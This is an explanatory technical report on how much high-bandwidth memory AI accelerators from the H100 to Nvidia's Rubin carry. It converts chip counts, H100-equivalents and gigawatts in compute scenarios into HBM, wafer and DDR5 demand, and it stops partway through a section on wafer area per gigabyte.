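# Memory per AI accelerator and the memory supply that compute scenarios require

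## What high-bandwidth memory is and how a chip count becomes a memory requirement

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast working memory inside AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run large AI models. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the HBM for them. People who write scenarios about the future of AI usually state computing power as a number of chips and leave out memory. But each chip needs its HBM before it can leave the factory, so anyone who assumes a number of AI chips in a given year also assumes enough HBM to build them.

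The memory requirement matters more than it did a few years ago because HBM has become scarce. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, says in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that memory became the bottleneck in chip production during 2025 and will probably remain one through 2027.

### DRAM, wafers and stacks

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a kind of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which holds the data a computer is working on. A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge on a capacitor, and a transistor lets the charge in and out. The memory is called "dynamic" because the charge leaks away and the data has to be rewritten repeatedly. Most personal computers and servers use a form of DRAM called DDR5. Phones and some servers use LPDDR5X, which draws less power.

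Factories make DRAM on wafers, discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. Each wafer carries hundreds of identical circuits, which the factory then saws apart into dies. Memory companies state their capacity in wafers per month. The number of gigabytes per wafer depends on how many bits fit on each die and how many of the dies work.

On an ordinary memory module, the dies sit side by side on a small circuit board. For HBM, the manufacturer stacks them, commonly 8 or 12 at a time, on a base die that handles communication with the processor. Vertical metal connections through the silicon carry power and data to each layer. Stacks of 8, 12 and 16 DRAM dies are called 8-Hi, 12-Hi and 16-Hi. A stack's capacity is the number of DRAM dies multiplied by the capacity of each. HBM4, the newest generation of the standard from the industry body JEDEC, allows dies of 24 or 32 gigabits. Eight bits make a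 byte, so a 24-gigabit die holds 3 gigabytes and a 12-Hi stack of them holds 36 gigabytes. The largest stack in the standard has 16 dies of 32 gigabits and holds 64 gigabytes.

The stacks sit right beside the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) explain why in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, a primer from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. A stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, has more than a thousand wires running to the processor, too many for a circuit board to carry in so small a space. The logic die and stacks therefore share an interposer, a thin slab with much finer wiring. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, joins them using a process called CoWoS. The short distance also saves time and energy. But space is limited, because the stacks can only line two edges of the logic die, while the other two carry connections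 to the rest of the system. To fit more memory along the same edge, designers have to make the stacks taller.

All this effort goes into increasing bandwidth, which is easy to confuse with capacity. Capacity is the amount of data a memory can hold, in gigabytes, and bandwidth is the amount it can deliver each second. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares a 48-gigabyte HBM4 stack, which delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second, with a 64-gigabyte DDR5 module, which delivers 51. Reading the whole stack once takes about 0.03 seconds, while reading the whole module takes about 1.25 seconds. Buyers choose HBM for its bandwidth, but the number of wafers it uses depends on capacity, so the memory requirement for a given number of chips is the sum of their gigabytes.

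### What an accelerator keeps in its memory

The largest fixed item in memory is usually the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of HBM, so the model needs at least two H100s.

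A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the chips must read the weights again for each token. An H100 reads about 3,000 gigabytes a second. Two H100s that each hold half the model would therefore need about 23 milliseconds per token for a single user, however fast their arithmetic was. Operators get more tokens from each read of the weights by serving many users at once, but each extra user adds data to store.

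That data is the key-value cache, or KV cache. To choose the next token, the model compares the current position with every earlier one in the conversation, a step that goes by the name of attention. Recomputing the earlier positions each time would be wasteful, so the accelerator stores two sets of numbers for each of them, the keys and the values. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size of the cache as:

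KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

A 70-billion-parameter model of the Llama type has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel units of the attention step). For every token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number, so the cache takes 327,680 bytes per token. One user's conversation of 128K tokens, about the length of a long novel, fills 42.9 gigabytes, more than half of an H100's memory. All users share one copy of the weights, but each has a separate cache unless their prompts overlap. A hundred simultaneous requests of 32K tokens need over 1,000 gigabytes for their caches, about the total memory of thirteen H100s, in addition to the memory for the weights.

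These amounts depend heavily on the model's design. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, keeps separate keys and values for every attention head. Patel and Singh calculate that its cache would reach 618 gigabytes at 128K tokens, a length far beyond what the model could handle. Later designs share keys and values between heads. Operators also compress caches or move idle ones to ordinary DRAM. Patel and colleagues doubt that such savings leave memory unused for long, since developers have tended to use each increase in HBM for larger models and longer conversations. Training also fills the memory, because it stores the weights, the intermediate results of each layer, and the corrections that the training procedure computes from those results.

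None of this is needed to calculate how much HBM a given number of chips requires, because the manufacturer fixes the amount on each chip at assembly, whatever the owner later runs on it.

### From chips to gigabytes, wafers and displaced DDR5

Three lines of arithmetic turn a number of chips into a demand on memory factories:

HBM required = sum over chip types of (chips × gigabytes per chip) ÷ packaging yield

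Wafers required = HBM required ÷ good gigabytes per wafer

DDR5 displaced = HBM required × trade ratio

The HBM line follows Epoch AI's method for estimating how much HBM each chip designer consumes, except that Epoch AI also multiplies by a price to get dollars. Ignoring packaging losses, one million H100s at 80 gigabytes each need 80 million gigabytes. One million of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, each with eight stacks of 36 gigabytes, or 288 gigabytes in total, need 288 million gigabytes, 3.6 times as much. Half a million of each need 40 million plus 144 million, or 184 million gigabytes.

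Memory has to be added up by chip type because a total chip count doesn't show how many of each type it includes. For instance, Nvidia's financial reports combine the H100, which has 80 gigabytes, with its successor, the H200, which has 141. A million chips from that combined category could therefore carry anything from 80 million to 141 million gigabytes. Epoch AI had to reconstruct the changeover from scattered news reports and remarks by Nvidia's chief executive before it could estimate how much memory the company had shipped.

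Packaging yield is the share of packages that work after TSMC has joined the logic die to its HBM stacks. The memory makers finish the stacks before this step, so when assembly fails, the stacks are usually scrapped with the rest of the package. Recovering a working stack would mean undoing a great many microscopic joints, although Patel and colleagues describe buyers in China desoldering HBM from GPU packages to get around export controls. Epoch AI treats the memory in failed packages as lost and puts the yield at 95 to 99 percent for the mature version of CoWoS, and somewhat lower for the version that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use. At 95 percent, a manufacturer who wants a million working Rubins has to start about 1,053,000, which raises the HBM requirement from 288 million to 303 million gigabytes. The same failure rate for a million H100s would waste only about 4 million gigabytes, because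 each H100 has less memory.

The number of good gigabytes per wafer depends on the number of dies on the wafer, the bits on each die, the share of dies that pass their tests and the share of stacks that survive bonding. Taller stacks are less likely to survive because they need more bonds. If each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, a stack with eight bonds survives about 92 percent of the time, and one with twelve about 89 percent. (Patel and colleagues print 87 percent for the taller stack, slightly less than the multiplication gives.) They add that real stacks do worse than this calculation suggests, because small misalignments that would be harmless at two or three layers add up. If a wafer gave 1,000 good gigabytes of HBM, a round number used only for illustration, the million H100s would take 80,000 wafers and the million Rubins 288,000.

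The trade ratio is the number of bits of DDR5 a factory could make on the wafer area used for one bit of HBM. S&P Global (2026) reports Micron's estimate that the ratio is above three and rising with each generation. At a ratio of exactly three, and assuming no packaging losses, the HBM in the million Rubins displaces 864 million gigabytes of DDR5, or 13.5 million 64-gigabyte server modules. The HBM in the million H100s displaces 240 million gigabytes.

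Wafers required and DDR5 displaced both measure the same use of wafers, so adding them together would count it twice. The displacement figure is the amount of DDR5 that those wafers could have yielded. Memory makers can convert DDR5 production to HBM by adding equipment, mainly for the vertical connections, so the two products compete for wafers. But a company that is opening new factories can make more of both, so actual DDR5 output need not fall by the amount displaced.

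### Stock and yearly output

Many scenarios give the number of chips in existence at some date, which is a stock. Memory factories have a yearly output, and comparing one with the other directly gives a meaningless answer. The production that a year requires is:

Chips to build in a year = stock at the end − stock at the start + chips retired during the year

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the hardware supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow from the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 100 million a year later, with 60 million produced during 2027. Comparing the full 100 million with one year of memory supply would overstate the demand on memory factories. Spreading it evenly over the five years of Dean's table would understate demand in the final year, because it would put production at 20 million instead of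 60 million. Fast growth concentrates memory demand in the latest years, when chips also tend to have the most memory.

Some HBM never reaches the stock of working chips. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Those chips contained nearly 99 million gigabytes of HBM, which is more than the amount in a million H100s. Chip companies also need the HBM before packaging begins, which Epoch AI estimates is at least eight weeks before the finished chip ships, so some of the memory in one year's chips was made the year before.

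### Chips, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

The example of a million H100s and a million Rubins used a count of chips. Scenarios also use H100-equivalents and gigawatts, and the amount of memory a figure implies depends on its unit.

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. To convert another chip, an analyst divides its arithmetic speed by the H100's at a stated precision, which is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses 8-bit operations, of which an H100 can in theory perform 1,979 trillion a second. Dean uses total processing performance, a measure from American export controls that multiplies the speed by the number of bits. The H100 scores about 15,800, which is 1,979 times 8, so the two definitions agree for the H100, but they can differ for chips that are especially fast at another precision.

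Neither definition includes memory. A new chip with four times the arithmetic speed of an old one and three times the memory has more memory per chip but less per H100-equivalent. Dean calls processing performance a strong proxy for the capacity to run models as well as to train them, but uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI research agents the chips could run. More recent evidence suggests that the proxy has weakened. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

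Gigawatts measure the electricity that chips draw, so they are the least direct measure of memory. OpenAI disclosed about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity for the end of 2025. To convert that into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI had to estimate which Nvidia chips OpenAI had installed each year, how much power a server draws per chip, and whether the disclosed figure included cooling. It arrived at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Converting gigawatts to gigabytes requires a similar estimate of the chip mix, because power draw and HBM capacity differ by chip type.

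## Memory per accelerator from the H100 to Rubin, per chip, per unit of computing power and per watt

Nvidia's chips accounted for about 69 percent of the HBM sold worldwide in 2025 by value, according to Epoch AI, so the memory on a typical accelerator depends mainly on which Nvidia models are in production. Across five models, from the H100 of 2022 to Rubin, HBM per chip rose from 80 to 288 gigabytes. Arithmetic speed rose by a larger factor, so Rubin has less memory per H100-equivalent than the H100 had, although the ratio went up and down from model to model.

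### Specifications

The speeds below are in petaflops, or thousand trillion calculations a second. BF16 and FP8 are formats that store each number in 16 and 8 bits, respectively. All rows describe the versions for large servers. The dates are announcement dates, except Rubin's, which is the date of Nvidia's first detailed presentation of the chip.

| Chip | Date | HBM | Stacks | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | BF16, dense | FP8, dense | Maximum power (W) |
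|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | March 2022 | HBM3 | 5 × 8-Hi | 80 | 3.35 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 700 |
| H200 | November 2023 | HBM3E | 6 × 8-Hi | 141 | 4.8 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 700 |
| B200 | March 2024 | HBM3E | 8 × 8-Hi | 192 | 8 | 2.25–2.5 | 4.5–5 | 1,200 |
| B300 | March 2025 | HBM3E | 8 × 12-Hi | 288 | 8 | 2.25–2.5 | 4.5–5 | 1,400 |
| Rubin | January 2026 | HBM4 | 8 × 12-Hi | 288 | 19.2 | 4 | 17.5 | 1,800–2,300 |

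Most of the figures for the four older chips come from a comparison Nvidia published with the B300, and most of the Rubin row comes from Nvidia's current product page. Rubin's power draw comes from *Vera Rubin*, a SemiAnalysis report on the new platform (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). Rubin's bandwidth is lower than the 22 terabytes a second that Nvidia had aimed for.

The word "dense" matters because many Nvidia data sheets quote speeds with sparsity, a technique that skips half the numbers in a calculation after the programmer has forced them to zero. Sparsity doubles the quoted speed, but Chu and colleagues write that programmers mostly ignored it because zeroing half the values made models less accurate. The H200 data sheet, for instance, lists 3,958 trillion FP8 operations a second, twice the dense figure, and marks the number with a footnote. Dividing the B200's sparse speed by the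 H100's dense speed would count each B200 as five H100s instead of about two and a half, and so halve the calculated memory per H100-equivalent.

The B200 and B300 have a range of speeds because Nvidia sells them in two main forms. In an eight-chip server, each chip reaches 2.25 petaflops at BF16, half the sparse figure that Nvidia lists. In the NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack that connects 72 chips, each chip reaches 2.5 petaflops, calculated the same way from Nvidia's rack specifications.

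Capacity figures also differ by whether they count all the installed memory or only the usable part. A B200 package contains 192 gigabytes of HBM, but less is usable. Nvidia lists 1,440 gigabytes for its eight-chip B200 server, or 180 per chip, while a pair of B200s in the rack has 372, or 186 each. For the B300, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives 278 usable gigabytes out of 288. Nvidia's totals for eight B300s differ in the same way. Its manual lists 2.3 terabytes, or 8 times 288 gigabytes, while the server specifications list 2.1. The H200's 141 gigabytes is also a usable figure, since its six stacks hold 144.

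Installed capacity is the right number for calculating memory demand, because memory makers have to produce the whole stack. Counting 180 gigabytes per B200 would leave out 12 million gigabytes of HBM for a million chips, about 6 percent of the total. For the H200, most estimates, including Epoch AI's, use 141 gigabytes, which leaves out only about 2 percent.

Memory capacity varies more among other companies' chips. AMD has matched or exceeded Nvidia's capacity since late 2023. Its published figures are 192 gigabytes for the MI300X, 256 for the MI325X and 288 for the MI355X, and it has announced 432 for the MI455X. Google's TPU v7 has 192 gigabytes, six times as much as its smaller predecessor, the v6e. Amazon's Trainium2 has 96 gigabytes and its Trainium3 has 144. Huawei's Ascend 910B has 64 gigabytes, in four stacks of the older HBM2E.

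### Where the 3.6-fold increase came from

The capacity of a package is the number of stacks, times the DRAM dies in each stack, times the gigabytes on each die.

| Chip | Stacks | Dies per stack | GB per die | DRAM dies in the package | Installed GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| H200 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 48 | 144 |
| B200 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 64 | 192 |
| B300 | 8 | 12 | 3 | 96 | 288 |
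| Rubin | 8 | 12 | 3 | 96 | 288 |

From the H100 to Rubin, the number of memory stacks per chip rose 1.6-fold, the number of dies per stack 1.5-fold and the capacity of each die 1.5-fold. Together, these account for the 3.6-fold increase in memory per chip.

The H100's logic die has connections for six memory stacks, but the product used only five (Nvidia, 2022). Nvidia did not give the stack height, but 16 gigabytes per stack corresponds to eight 16-gigabit dies. The H200 kept the same logic die and added the sixth stack. It also moved from 16-gigabit to 24-gigabit DRAM dies, which increased capacity 1.5-fold, compared with 1.2-fold from the extra stack.

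With the B200, Nvidia put two large logic dies in one package. Their longer combined edge made room for eight memory stacks, which accounts for the whole increase of a third over the H200's installed memory. The B300 then went from eight stacks of 24 gigabytes to eight of 36, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300*. Its memory dies were no denser, but each stack had twelve of them instead of eight.

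Rubin did not increase memory capacity. Chu and colleagues describe the same basic arrangement as in Blackwell, with two logic dies and eight memory stacks. Bandwidth increased because Rubin uses HBM4, which has twice as many data connections per stack. Each stack delivers 2.4 terabytes a second, up from 1 on the B300.

The move to 24-gigabit dies was the only change that added memory without adding DRAM dies to the package. The rest of the increase came from using more dies, with 96 in a Rubin, 2.4 times as many as in an H100.

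The HBM4 standard still allows for more memory per chip, since eight of its largest stacks, at 64 gigabytes each, would provide 512 gigabytes. In August 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra, Rubin's planned successor, to carry 1,024 gigabytes of the later HBM4E, but Nvidia has since reduced its plans.

Dividing capacity by bandwidth gives the time a chip takes to read its whole memory once. This is about 24 milliseconds for an H100, 29 for an H200, 24 for a B200, 36 for a B300 and 15 for a Rubin. If a chip had to read its full memory for each new token, each user would get at most about 28 tokens a second on a B300 and 67 on a Rubin. Capacity grew faster than bandwidth with the H200 and again with the B300, but bandwidth grew enough with Rubin to bring the read time below the H100's.

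### Why buyers wanted more memory

The H200 helps show the effect of memory because little else changed from the H100. CRN's *Nvidia’s H200 GPU To One-Up H100 With 141GB Of HBM3e* (2023) describes the two chips as otherwise identical, and their arithmetic speed and maximum power are the same. Yet Nvidia reports that a single H200 ran Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 1.9 times as fast as a single H100.

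In Nvidia's test, the H100 worked on 8 requests at once and the H200 on 32. Nvidia doesn't say how many bytes it used for each weight, but at two bytes the model wouldn't fit on an H100. At one byte it takes 70 gigabytes, which leaves 10 gigabytes free on an H100 and 71 on an H200, about seven times as much.

Each request in the test had about 2,000 tokens of input and 128 of output. At the 327,680 bytes per token worked out earlier for a Llama-type model of this size, each request's KV cache takes about 0.7 gigabytes. The H100 has room for eight requests, which need less than 6 gigabytes, but not for 32, which need almost 23. The H200 can therefore spread each read of the weights over four times as many requests, and it also reads memory 1.4 times as fast.

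Nvidia chose the example, and the results were preliminary. A 70-billion-parameter model nearly fills an H100's memory, so any extra memory helps a lot. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was spread over eight chips, the H200's advantage was 1.6-fold, using batches of 128 requests compared with 64 on the H100.

The B300 repeated the pattern, though its logic die also changed somewhat. Its BF16 and FP8 speeds are the same as the B200's, but Nvidia increased the speed at FP4, a 4-bit format, by half and doubled the speed of one operation in the attention step. The other main change was 50 percent more HBM. Nvidia says the extra memory is for larger batches and longer contexts. CRN Asia's *In DeepSeek era, Nvidia fixes on Blackwell Ultra’s AI money-making potential* (2025) reports that the company designed the chip for reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. These models write long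 chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and every step adds to the cache.

Nvidia also advertises that one B300 can hold a model of more than 300 billion parameters. This is true with Nvidia's version of FP4 but not with FP8, at which the weights alone would take 300 gigabytes. By the company's figures, its FP4 cuts that by a factor of about 1.8, to 167 gigabytes. This leaves 121 gigabytes for caches on a B300 and would leave 25 on a B200. So for this model, 50% more memory gives nearly five times as much room for users' conversations. The gain is much smaller for a model that fills only a small part of the chip.

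Examples from Patel and colleagues give some idea of how quickly the caches have grown. GPT-4 worked on a question for tens of seconds, while OpenAI's Deep Research could take tens of minutes, and contexts now often exceed hundreds of thousands of tokens. Operators without enough memory have had to serve reasoning models in smaller batches, which makes each answer more expensive. Training also uses more memory now, because in reinforcement learning the model generates many answers, often with a second model to grade them.

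Chu and colleagues doubt that HBM alone can store the caches of many users with long conversations, and Nvidia is adding a separate layer of flash storage for caches not in immediate use. This may be partly why Rubin could stay at 288 gigabytes. Competition explains some of the emphasis on bandwidth. Nvidia first advertised 13 terabytes a second for Rubin, then asked the memory makers for much faster HBM4 to catch up with AMD's MI450.

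### Memory per H100-equivalent

Scenarios that count H100-equivalents need a different figure:

Memory per H100-equivalent = gigabytes on the chip ÷ (speed of the chip ÷ speed of an H100)

The number of H100-equivalents in a Rubin is its speed divided by an H100's, and both speeds have to be dense and at the same precision. At BF16, a Rubin does 4 petaflops and an H100 does 0.99, so a Rubin counts as 4.04 H100-equivalents, and its 288 gigabytes of memory come to 71 gigabytes for each. At FP8, the speeds are 17.5 and 1.98 petaflops, so a Rubin counts as 8.84 H100-equivalents with 33 gigabytes each.

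| Chip | H100-equivalents at BF16 | GB per H100-equivalent at BF16 | H100-equivalents at FP8 | GB per H100-equivalent at FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| H200 | 1 | 141 | 1 | 141 |
| B200 | 2.3–2.5 | 76–84 | 2.3–2.5 | 76–84 |
| B300 | 2.3–2.5 | 114–127 | 2.3–2.5 | 114–127 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 71 | 8.8 | 33 |

For the B200 and B300, the higher figures for memory per unit of computing power are for eight-chip servers, and the lower ones are for NVL72 racks, where the chips run faster. All the figures are based on installed memory except the H200's, which uses the customary 141 gigabytes. Based on usable memory, the B200's figures would be 74 to 79.

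Neither memory column rises or falls steadily. The figures rise when Nvidia upgrades the memory and leaves arithmetic throughput mostly unchanged, as with the H200 and the B300. They fall when it introduces a new logic design, as with the B200 and Rubin. Rubin is 11 percent below the H100 at BF16 and 59 percent below it at FP8.

Rubin's results differ so much by precision because its arithmetic units handle twice as many numbers per cycle as the B200's only in FP8 and FP4. Chu and colleagues break down the FP8 improvement over the NVL72 version of the B200 into three parts: 224 processing blocks instead of 160, a clock 25 percent faster, and this doubling. These multiply to 3.5. Without the doubling, the product would be 1.75, and the BF16 speed that Nvidia lists is slightly lower, at 1.6 times the B200's. Chu and colleagues take the limited doubling as a sign that Nvidia expects most training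 and everyday use to move to the shorter formats.

If Nvidia is right, shorter formats make the drop to 33 gigabytes less severe, but only where the owner of a Rubin uses a shorter format than the owner of an H100 did. A model stored at FP8 takes half as much memory as the same model at BF16, but an H100 can run FP8 models too, and the table already compares the two chips at that precision. Bandwidth per H100-equivalent has also fallen at FP8, from 3.35 terabytes a second on an H100 to 2.2 on a Rubin, though at BF16 it has risen to 4.8.

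The choice of chip affects how much memory a compute scenario requires even more than the choice of precision does. One million H100-equivalents at FP8, the basis that Epoch AI uses, could be one million H200s with a total of 141 million gigabytes of HBM, or about 113,000 Rubins with 33 million gigabytes, less than a quarter as much.

Dean uses total processing performance, the export-control score, which takes the highest score a chip reaches at any precision. Rubin scores 140,000 at both FP8 and FP4, or 8.8 times the H100's score, so its memory per H100-equivalent stays at 33 gigabytes. In the rack, the B300 scores about 40,000 at BF16 or FP8, but 60,000 at FP4, where it does 15 petaflops. At the FP4 score, it counts as 3.8 H100-equivalents, and its memory per H100-equivalent drops from 114 gigabytes to 76.

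Chips from other designers don't follow Nvidia's sequence. Google's TPU v7 has about 82 gigabytes of memory per H100-equivalent, based on its published FP8 speed of 4.6 petaflops, which is close to the original H100. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1.3 petaflops, has about 146 gigabytes. A scenario in which these chips are a large share of the stock needs more HBM per unit of computing power than one that relies on Rubin.

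### Memory per kilowatt

For scenarios measured in gigawatts, the useful figure is gigabytes of memory per kilowatt. Using the chip's power rating alone overstates this figure, because a server also powers processors, network equipment and often fans. An H100 on its own has 114 gigabytes per kilowatt, but Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight of them, has 63 at its maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts.

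| System | Chips | Installed HBM (GB) | Power (kW) | GB per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 8 | 640 | 10.2 | 63 |
| DGX H200 | 8 | 1,152 | 10.2 | 113 |
| DGX B200 | 8 | 1,536 | 14.3 | 107 |
| DGX B300 | 8 | 2,304 | 14.5 | 159 |
| GB200 NVL72 (B200) | 72 | 13,824 | 120–140 | 99–115 |
| GB300 NVL72 (B300) | 72 | 20,736 | 120–140 | 148–173 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 20,736 | 180–220 | 94–115 |

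The rack power ranges are from Chu and colleagues, who give a single range for both Blackwell racks. The B300 rack is probably toward the upper end of that range, since each B300 can draw 200 watts more than a B200.

The memory upgrades also stand out in memory per kilowatt. The H200 server has 80 percent more memory than the H100 server at the same power, and the B300 server has 50 percent more than the B200 server while drawing 0.2 kilowatts more. Memory per kilowatt then falls by roughly a third with Rubin, whose rack has exactly as much HBM as the B300 rack but draws about 50 percent more power. Rubin's memory per kilowatt is still 1.5 to 1.8 times that of the H100 server.

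Computing power per kilowatt has risen much more than memory per kilowatt. An H100 server does about 1.6 petaflops per kilowatt at FP8, and a Rubin rack does 5.7 to 7. In a scenario that holds electricity constant, replacing H100s with Rubins gives around four times the FP8 computing power but less than twice the memory, and replacing B300s with Rubins reduces the memory requirement.

One gigawatt of server power can run H100 servers with about 63 million gigabytes of HBM, B300 servers with 159 million, or Rubin racks with 94 to 115 million. A data center that draws a gigawatt in total would have less HBM, because some of the electricity goes to cooling and other equipment outside the racks.

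Nvidia's own example for Rubin is more generous than this. The company fits 40,000 Rubins into a 100-megawatt site, with 12 million gigabytes of HBM in total (11.5 million before rounding). That allows 2.5 kilowatts per chip, the same as in a rack running at 180 kilowatts. If the 100 megawatts include cooling and the wider network, the racks must run below 180 kilowatts. Nvidia notes that the figures assume its DSX site design.

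Operators can run the chips more slowly to use less power. Rubin's two power levels, 1,800 and 2,300 watts, are software settings on identical hardware. Chu and colleagues find that the higher setting raises the rack's power draw by 20 percent but speeds up the work by much less. Several large operators already ran earlier Nvidia chips below their maximum power, either to save energy or because they didn't have enough electricity. Doing so lets a company install more chips per megawatt, which requires more HBM, so a scenario in gigawatts can't be converted into HBM demand using the maximum ratings alone.

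### The average chip shipped

A new Nvidia chip replaces the old one gradually after its announcement, because customers have existing orders, production takes time to build up, and some buyers can only get the older model. The H100-to-H200 changeover is the best-documented example because Epoch AI tried to estimate the total HBM bandwidth of all AI chips shipped.

To split Nvidia's combined sales figure, Epoch AI assumed that the H200's share followed an S-shaped curve. The curve depends on the date when the H200 reached half of shipments, the speed of the change and the final share. The researchers drew many random combinations of these three values and gave more weight to those that agreed with six pieces of public evidence. Four were estimates of the H200's share in particular quarters, and the other two were totals: about 2 million H200s produced, and about 4 million H100s and H200s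 sold outside China by October 2025.

Nvidia announced the H200 in November 2023 (Nvidia, 2023). It delivered the first one to OpenAI in March 2024, and mass production began late in the second quarter. According to the evidence Epoch AI used, the H200 made up about 5 percent of combined H100 and H200 shipments in that quarter, 25 percent in the next, 55 percent at the end of 2024 and 85 percent in early 2025. With 80 gigabytes on the H100 and 141 on the H200, these shares give an average of 83 gigabytes per chip, then 95, 114 and 132. At the end of 2024, a full year after the announcement, the average was still 27 gigabytes below the H200's capacity.

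Some of these shares are rough estimates. For the third quarter of 2024, the market research firm TrendForce wrote only that the H200's share was "remaining limited", which Epoch AI interpreted as 25 percent. If the share had been 10 percent, the average would have been 86 gigabytes, and at 40 percent it would have been 104. The model accounts for some of this uncertainty by treating the evidence as approximate. The shares for later quarters are more reliable because cloud companies had begun to offer the H200 by then.

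The B300 took over faster, making up 63 percent of Nvidia's unit sales by the last quarter of 2025, about nine months after its announcement. Average memory per chip would have been 252 gigabytes if all the other chips had been B200s, or 234 if they had all been H200s. Nvidia kept making the H200 after the B300 appeared. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished 45 percent of its unsold H200s in the third quarter of 2025.

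The gap is wider for Google's chips. Epoch AI estimates that 310,000 TPU v7s and 131,000 v6es shipped in the first quarter of 2026, though both figures have wide margins of error. The v7, the newest TPU, has 192 gigabytes of memory and the v6e has 32, so the average across these shipments is about 144 gigabytes, three-quarters of the v7's memory.

Adding up every chip type in this way, Epoch AI estimates that 70 million terabytes a second of HBM bandwidth have shipped since 2022, equivalent to 21 million H100s, and that the total is growing 4.1-fold a year. When the researchers varied their assumptions about which version of each chip had sold, the total ranged from 68 to 75 million and the annual growth from 4.0-fold to 4.5-fold. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei that have left the manufacturer, including any still waiting for a data center or no longer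 in use.

Bandwidth gives only a rough estimate of capacity. An H100 has 24 gigabytes of memory per terabyte per second of bandwidth, and a B300 has 36. If the other chips have similar ratios, the chips shipped contain about 1.7 to 2.5 exabytes of HBM. The growth rate of bandwidth doesn't carry over to capacity either, because a Rubin has 2.4 times the bandwidth of a B300 but the same capacity.

That switch also changes the effect of the lag. While capacity was rising, using the newest chip's specifications for every chip overstated the memory requirement. For a mix of B300s and Rubins, it makes no difference if the requirement is calculated per chip, since both have 288 gigabytes, but it understates the requirement if calculated per H100-equivalent, because the B300 has more memory for its computing power. Suppose a company owns a million B300s in racks and a million Rubins. Together they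 have 576 million gigabytes of memory and, at FP8, 11.4 million H100-equivalents of computing power, or 51 gigabytes per H100-equivalent. Using Rubin's figure of 33 gigabytes for both chips would miss over a third of the memory. Averaging the B300's 114 and Rubin's 33 would give 73, which is too high because each Rubin contributes three and a half times as many H100-equivalents as each B300.

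## How much wafer area a gigabyte of HBM takes compared with ordinary DRAM

A B300 and a Rubin both have 288 gigabytes of HBM, but of different generations, so a million of each may take different numbers of wafers. Micron puts the trade ratio, the wafer area per gigabyte relative to DDR5, at about three for HBM3E, which the B300 uses, and higher for HBM4, which Rubin uses. The cells that store the bits are nearly the same in all three types of memory, and the difference in area comes from the circuits around the cells and from defective dies and stacks.

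### Where the extra area goes

Even in ordinary DRAM, the cells take up only about half of the die, according to *Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands* (Woo, Elsasser and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by engineers from Rambus and Samsung. The other half holds the circuits that find, read and deliver the data. The cells sit in blocks of more than a thousand rows by a thousand columns, and each block needs drivers to switch on a row and amplifiers to detect the cells' tiny charges. Large blocks spread these circuits over more cells, which keeps the cost per bit low, but their longer wires weaken the signal.

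Many blocks form a bank, which has its own decoders and control circuits. A bank can open only one row at a time, so a memory that delivers a lot of data at once needs many banks working in parallel. A DDR5 die has 32 banks and an HBM4 die has 256, according to Micron's talk at Hot Chips, a chip design conference (Tom's Hardware, *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*, 2026). On a 24-gigabit die, that comes to 768 megabits per bank for DDR5 and 96 for HBM4. HBM3E, the previous generation, has half as many banks per die as HBM4, at 128 (ServeTheHome, *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026).

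HBM also needs much wider paths to carry data off the die, and more wiring for power, because an HBM3E die can supply 256 gigabytes a second, compared with about 8 for a DDR5 die. GDDR7, the memory on gaming graphics cards, gives an idea of how much area speed requires even without stacking. Its density is usually around 70 percent of LPDDR5X's because the control circuits for fast access take up more of the die, according to *ISSCC 2026*, a SemiAnalysis review of a circuit design conference (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026). According to the same review, the new LPDDR6 standard divides each die into two sections with separate control circuits, and the duplication takes up about 5 percent of the die area.

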